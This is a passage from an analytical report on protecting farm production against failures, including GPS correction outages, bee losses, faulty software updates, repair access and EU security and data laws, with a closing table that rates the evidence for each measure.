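None of these studies included a software failure, so it can only be inferred that extra crops protect against one. If guidance failed in May, a farm with half its land in winter wheat, which farmers sow in autumn, would have only the other half to plant. But the wheat drill probably uses the same correction signal, so a long outage would disrupt the planting of both crops. The extra crops also need more labour and a buyer, and alfalfa is hard to sell where nobody keeps cattle.

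### Wild bees, self-fertile almonds and better mite control

Wild insects already do a lot of pollination. In *Wild Pollinators Enhance Fruit Set of Crops Regardless of Honey Bee Abundance* (2013), Garibaldi and colleagues found that, across 41 crop systems worldwide, extra visits from wild insects raised the share of flowers that set fruit about twice as much as the same number of extra honeybee visits. Wild insects can also work in worse weather than honeybees. Brittain, Kremen and Klein report in *Biodiversity buffers pollination from changes in environmental conditions* (2013) that high winds reduced flower visits in Californian almond orchards that had only honeybees, but not in orchards with a variety of bees.

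The evidence that growers can create this service by planting flowers is weaker. *The effectiveness of flower strips and hedgerows on pest control, pollination services and crop yield* (Albrecht and colleagues, 2020) combines data from 529 sites. Flower strips improved pest control in the neighbouring field by 16% on average, but their effect on pollination varied and yields did not rise consistently. Older strips with more plant species worked better, and the benefit faded quickly with distance from the strip. A large almond orchard that flowers in February, when few wild bees are flying, would still need hives.

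Self-fertile almond trees reduce the number of hives needed, but they still benefit from bees. In *Bees increase crop yield in an alleged pollinator-independent almond variety*, Sáez and colleagues (2020) found that trees of one such variety yielded about 20% more nuts by weight with bees than without. Beekman reports that Elina Niño, the Davis bee specialist who oversaw the Beewise trial, told growers in December 2025 that self-fertile almonds still need one hive an acre to be profitable.

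If all 1.39 million acres of Californian almonds were self-fertile, growers would need about 1.4 million colonies instead of 2.6 million. The difference of 1.2 million is three-quarters of the number that died in the 2024–25 die-off. But the change would take decades, because an almond orchard lasts roughly 25 years and growers would not remove healthy young trees to switch. If they replanted 4% of the acreage each year with only self-fertile trees, demand would fall by about 48,000 colonies a year.

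A second effective mite treatment would have done more to prevent the losses of 2025. Beekman notes that California registered two more varroa products that year, and that breeders are making progress with queens whose colonies suppress mites naturally. *A derived honey bee stock confers resistance to Varroa destructor and associated viral transmission* (O'Shea-Wheller et al., 2022) reports a trial of one resistant stock involving 366 colonies in a commercial operation. Without an autumn mite treatment, 62.5% of the resistant colonies survived the winter, compared with 3% of ordinary ones. This is among the strongest results for any measure discussed here. Resistant stock would not protect colonies from pesticides or a lack of forage, and if every beekeeper bought queens from the same line, their colonies would share its weaknesses.

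### Backups for positioning

A farm can protect itself against losing its correction signal with a second source that shares no satellite or mast with the first, such as its own base station and radio. This would have protected farms during the April 2023 failure in Australia and New Zealand, when GPS itself kept working. Eight weeks later, Australia's grains research body, GRDC, held a webinar on how to manage future outages and what the options cost (GRDC, 2023).

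The cost of a backup subscription may be hard to justify for many farms. Mark Dillon's subscription in New Zealand came to about US$1,500 a tractor. Suppose a second subscription costs the same and prevents one outage every five years. A one-week delay would cost an Illinois farm an estimated $2,066 to $2,754, or about $410 to $550 a year when averaged over five years. A three-week delay raises the annual figure to between $2,500 and $3,300. The backup pays for itself only if outages are frequent or likely to run into bad weather. Neighbours could get a backup more cheaply by sharing one base station.

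A second correction source doesn't protect against jamming, and does little against a solar storm that disturbs the satellite signals themselves. Receivers that use several satellite systems can keep working when one system fails. When Europe's Galileo system went down for about a week in July 2019, most users barely noticed because their devices also used GPS. These receivers may also help in a patchy solar storm, but the evidence that John Deere's SF7000 did better in May 2024 than its older SF3000 and SF6000 comes from the company itself. An independent laboratory could test this fairly easily by running all three models at surveyed points during the next solar storm.

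Warnings are the cheapest measure, but Griffin and colleagues think they would probably not be enough to prevent production losses. A farmer warned on Thursday that guidance may fail on Friday can plant late into the night, but many farms already plant at close to full capacity in a good week. Borrowing a second planter would be difficult because neighbours would have heard the same warning and would need their own.

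False alarms are another problem. Griffin and colleagues count 33 days between 2013 and early 2025 when geomagnetic activity reached 7 on a scale that ends at 9, but only three when it reached 8.5. If a service had sent an alert at 7, 30 of its 33 warnings would have been for lesser storms, and some farmers would have stopped reading them. Griffin and colleagues see more use in a "nowcast", which reports that the signal in a region is currently bad. Farmers still couldn't plant with a bad signal, but they wouldn't waste time looking for a fault in their own tractors.

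### Working by hand and offline

During the May 2024 solar storm, farmers who still had mechanical row markers kept planting as usual, which is evidence for keeping a manual method. The comparison is informal, and farms with markers tend to have smaller planters. Marker arms are impractical on a planter 120 feet wide. The realistic fallback for those machines is a setting that lets the driver plant without a GPS position and accept crooked rows and some double planting. At least one Minnesota grower's planter had no such setting. Adding one would cost a manufacturer little compared with the price of the machine, although section control still wouldn't work.

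The manual skills needed when software fails can decline without practice. The best evidence comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble tracking their position and identifying failures. Tractor drivers might likewise still be able to steer straight but forget how to set up the planter without its display. Planting one field without the automation each spring would be a cheap way to check, and it would also reveal a missing cable or a setting that the last update removed.

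Working offline protects against a failed server or a lost mobile connection. Spot sprayers already run their image models on board. Farmers can also load a planting prescription onto the tractor the night before, so that they lose only the latest changes if the platform goes down. The logic is sound, but there seems to be no published comparison of how farms with and without offline copies coped with an outage. A local copy will also contain any mistakes in the original.

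### Different models, staged updates and independent tests

In the Moroccan fertilizer study, running different models on different farms reduced shared errors on paper. Giving each farm a single model this way lowers accuracy, however, because some farms must use a worse one. An ensemble can avoid this loss, as in India, where a combined monsoon forecast was more accurate than any of the models in it. A national service could therefore combine models whose errors are as unrelated as possible and keep a second, separately run service for outages. The Indian result supports combining models to improve accuracy, but the separate service is only a proposal.

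Staged release means sending an update to a few machines before the rest. The strongest argument for it comes from outside farming. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers all at once, and the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers before the company withdrew it 78 minutes later.

Suppose a vendor with 100,000 machines updates 1,000 of them first. A fault that stops every updated machine would then disable 1% of the fleet instead of all of it, but a fault that stops one machine in 1,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in the first group. A fault in a planter update released in January may also not show up until planting in April. Vendors could address this by testing on farms in the other hemisphere, or by freezing all but urgent updates before planting. These measures delay updates, which matters when an update fixes a security flaw.

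Tractors have long been tested independently. In 1919, Nebraska passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove their claims at a state laboratory before selling tractors there. Avent and colleagues ran somewhat similar trials of spot sprayers, which showed how many weeds each setting missed, though the manufacturer was involved. A public laboratory could repeat such trials after every major software update. They would measure average errors well, but finding errors that appear only in an unusual spring would take many sites and years.

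Incident reporting is meant to let others learn from a failure. AGCO disclosed the PTx break-in 22 days after finding it, under a US rule that gives listed companies four business days from when they decide an incident is material. That rule is meant for investors and does not require a company to tell farmers which products to worry about. A 2022 law will require critical-infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours, once its detailed rules take effect. The 2024 draft of those rules would have covered Deere and AGCO but exempted most farms because of their size. Neither requirement would necessarily cover a bad nitrogen recommendation, since it would not involve an attack.

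### Advisers, exercises and grain stores

A public agronomist who walks the fields could notice that a program's advice does not suit the district. There is decent evidence that good advice helps farmers, but not that advisers catch software errors. *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes* (Waddington and colleagues, 2014) reviewed programmes that teach groups of farmers in their own fields over a season. Participants used less pesticide and harvested about 13% more, but the neighbours who were supposed to learn from them gained little. Human advisers are expensive, which is why India built a telephone service. It would be cheaper to keep a few advisers in each district to check a sample of the software's advice every week.

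Evidence that emergency exercises help comes mainly from hospitals, where staff usually come away more confident and better informed. It is less clear whether they perform better in a real emergency. In a 2015 food simulation called Food Chain Reaction, officials and executives played through a decade of failed harvests and export bans. The simulation tested diplomacy but did not test whether a county could plant without satellites. GAO found American agencies falling short of their legal duties on food-sector cybersecurity in two areas, one of which was emergency preparedness. The six private organisations it interviewed said they were already passing on alerts and guidance, and that there was an increased need to work with the government.

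Grain reserves protect against a lost harvest whatever the cause, even one that nobody foresaw. In 2008 Japan signalled that it might release imported rice from its stores, and world prices fell over the following weeks although almost none of the rice was shipped. Slayton and Timmer had proposed the release in *Japan, China and Thailand Can Solve the Rice Crisis*. This one episode can't prove that the announcement lowered prices, since new harvests were also coming in.

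Mason and Myers (2013), in *The effects of the Food Reserve Agency on maize markets in Zambia*, estimate that the agency steadied maize prices but raised them by 17 to 19% on average between 2003 and 2008. The higher prices helped farmers with maize to sell and hurt poorer people who had to buy it.

A grain reserve large enough to cover the 360,000-tonne shortfall in the invented small country would cost about $22 million a year, at $60 a tonne for storage and interest. Importing the grain after the failure would cost $144 million. If such a failure came once in 20 years, the reserve would cost three times as much as the imports. A reserve makes sense for a country that might be unable to import at any price, as Sri Lanka nearly was, but less sense for one with ample foreign currency.

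### The repair case against Deere

Repair rights matter to the food supply because a machine can break during the few weeks when it is needed. A 12-row planter covers about 159 acres in a ten-hour day, so waiting two days for a dealer's technician puts planting about 320 acres behind.

On 8 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and five states settled a case accusing Deere of monopolising repairs by giving only its dealers the software that can carry out every electronic repair. Deere did not admit wrongdoing. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) requires Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair tools that its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. Their functions include reading and clearing fault codes, calibrating equipment, installing software on replacement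 parts, and restarting a machine after an emissions fault. Deere must also offer new tools once more than half of its dealers have them.

Several deadlines directly affect planting. Software for many planters built between 2004 and 2021 was due on 1 August 2026, and the ability to diagnose and reprogram machines offline is due on 31 December. Farmers will get the tools for one supplier's engines only if that supplier approves.

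The FTC's case page still lists the matter as pending. The order will have the force of law only once the judge signs it, but Deere has agreed to follow it in the meantime. That makes it stronger than the earlier voluntary agreements. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that the tools promised under those agreements were often missing, overpriced or worse than the dealers' own, and that farmers had few ways to enforce the agreements.

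A proposed settlement in a separate class action would pay $99 million to people who used Deere's dealers for large repairs from January 2018. That would return between 26% and 53% of what they were allegedly overcharged, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) describes an emergency request from a Missouri farmer who checked the records of 13 farms and says he found missing invoices and duplicates. The payments would compensate farmers for past repairs but would not help them get a broken planter working again.

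No one has yet measured whether the new tools reduce downtime. The only public figure on their use, which Tsai quotes from Deere, is about a thousand users a day. That is small compared with the nearly 1.2 million connected machines worldwide, but farmers need a repair tool only when something breaks, so daily use is a poor guide to how many could turn to it. The order requires Deere to report its prices, licences and complaints to the FTC, but not the hours that machines stand idle, which would be the most useful number for judging the effect on harvests.

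The main objection is that open access gives attackers more opportunities. It deserves some weight, because the order covers tools that can disable an electronic lock or immobiliser during a repair, and others that install software wirelessly. A thief with a stolen login could misuse both. But the order also lists secure logins and a check that the user has authority over the machine. Restricting the tools to dealers did not keep attackers out either, since Sick Codes got in through Deere's web services in 2021, when farmers had no such access.

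The risk to the food supply depends more on how many machines one login can reach than on how many people have a login. An account that can update a whole fleet is a large risk even if only a dealer holds it, whereas thousands of farmers can own a tool that needs a cable and works on one tractor with little risk. Offline repair helps because it needs no remote connection and keeps a machine repairable when the server is down.

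### Security and data law

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating connected machines, with three laws that cover different parts of the problem.

The Data Act has applied since September 2025. It gives anyone who owns or leases a connected machine, such as a tractor, the right to obtain the data it generates and share it with another company. Machines that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must make the data directly accessible where feasible. Cloud providers must also let customers switch providers, and can't charge them for switching from January 2027. These rules should make it easier for farmers to keep a second platform ready or have an independent agronomist check a prescription. Farmers still don't get the vendor's model, so they can't see how it reached its advice. A manufacturer can restrict access to data where sharing it would seriously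 endanger people's safety. This partly answers the security objection, but manufacturers could also use it as an excuse to withhold data.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the products themselves. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must design products securely and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Tractors often work for 20 years or more, so many could still be in use after their guaranteed updates end. The law would clearly have applied to a case like the FJDynamics steering kit if attackers had exploited it.

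NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, covers medium-sized and large food processors, food wholesalers and machinery makers. These companies must manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents, starting with a warning within 24 hours. The directive does not cover ordinary farms, which spares them paperwork they could hardly handle but leaves a gap where thousands of small farms depend on one small supplier. EU countries had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but many were late.

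There seems to be no study of whether any of these laws has reduced attacks, outages or losses on farms. Such a study would be hard to do well, because better reporting raises the number of known incidents even if the true number falls.

In the United States, a bill introduced in 2025, the Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act, would require the Department of Agriculture to study threats to the sector every two years and run a crisis exercise every year. It would not set security standards for tractors or platforms. Another bill, the Cybersecurity in Agriculture Act, would fund regional research centres.

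Funding for the equipment is being handled separately. Cameron (2026) reports in *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* that leaders of the two agriculture committees released an agreed farm bill on 6 December and that Congress had until 11 December to pass it. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) has a section on precision agriculture in its conservation loan programme. A lender could reasonably ask that equipment bought with public help have a manual mode and run offline. This requirement is only a proposal, but it would cost the government almost nothing.

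### How the measures compare

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated refuges | Resistant insects | Tested: multi-year field monitoring in several countries |
| Fewer sprays, guided by thresholds or forecasts | Resistance, harm to other insects | Tested for spray use and disease control; the effect on resistance is supported by farm records |
| Pesticide mixtures | Resistant weeds | Supported, with conflicting farm records |
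| Yearly pesticide rotation | Resistant weeds | Weak: no clear benefit in two large farm studies |
| Longer crop rotations, mixed varieties | Bad weather, disease, reliance on fertilizer | Tested; protection from software faults is inferred |
| Mite-resistant bees | Colony deaths when mite treatment fails | Tested in one commercial operation |
| Wild pollinator habitat | Too few honeybees, poor flying weather | Tested, with mixed results for yield |
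| Self-fertile almonds | Shortage of hives | Tested; trees still need about one hive an acre |
| Second correction source | Loss of one correction service | Supported by the 2023 outage |
| Receivers using several satellite systems | Loss of one system, some solar storms | Supported by the 2019 Galileo outage and a maker's account |
| Signal-quality warnings | Time wasted on diagnosis | Proposed; unlikely to prevent lost production |
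| Manual planting mode | Any loss of positioning | Supported by farmers' reports from 2024 |
| Offline machines and saved prescriptions | Server or network failure | Proposed |
| Combining different models | Shared errors | Supported by one model and India's forecasts |
| Staged updates | Faulty or malicious software | Supported by failures in other industries |
| Independent testing | Undisclosed errors in products | Supported by sprayer trials |
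| Incident reporting, emergency exercises | Slow or confused response | Proposed for farming |
| Public agronomists | Bad advice going unnoticed | Tested for training farmers, not for catching software errors |
| Grain reserves | A lost harvest from any cause | Supported by past price crises; costly |
| Repair access | Machines idle in the season | Supported in principle; no measured effect |
| EU data and security laws | Lock-in, insecure products, unreported attacks | No measured effect |
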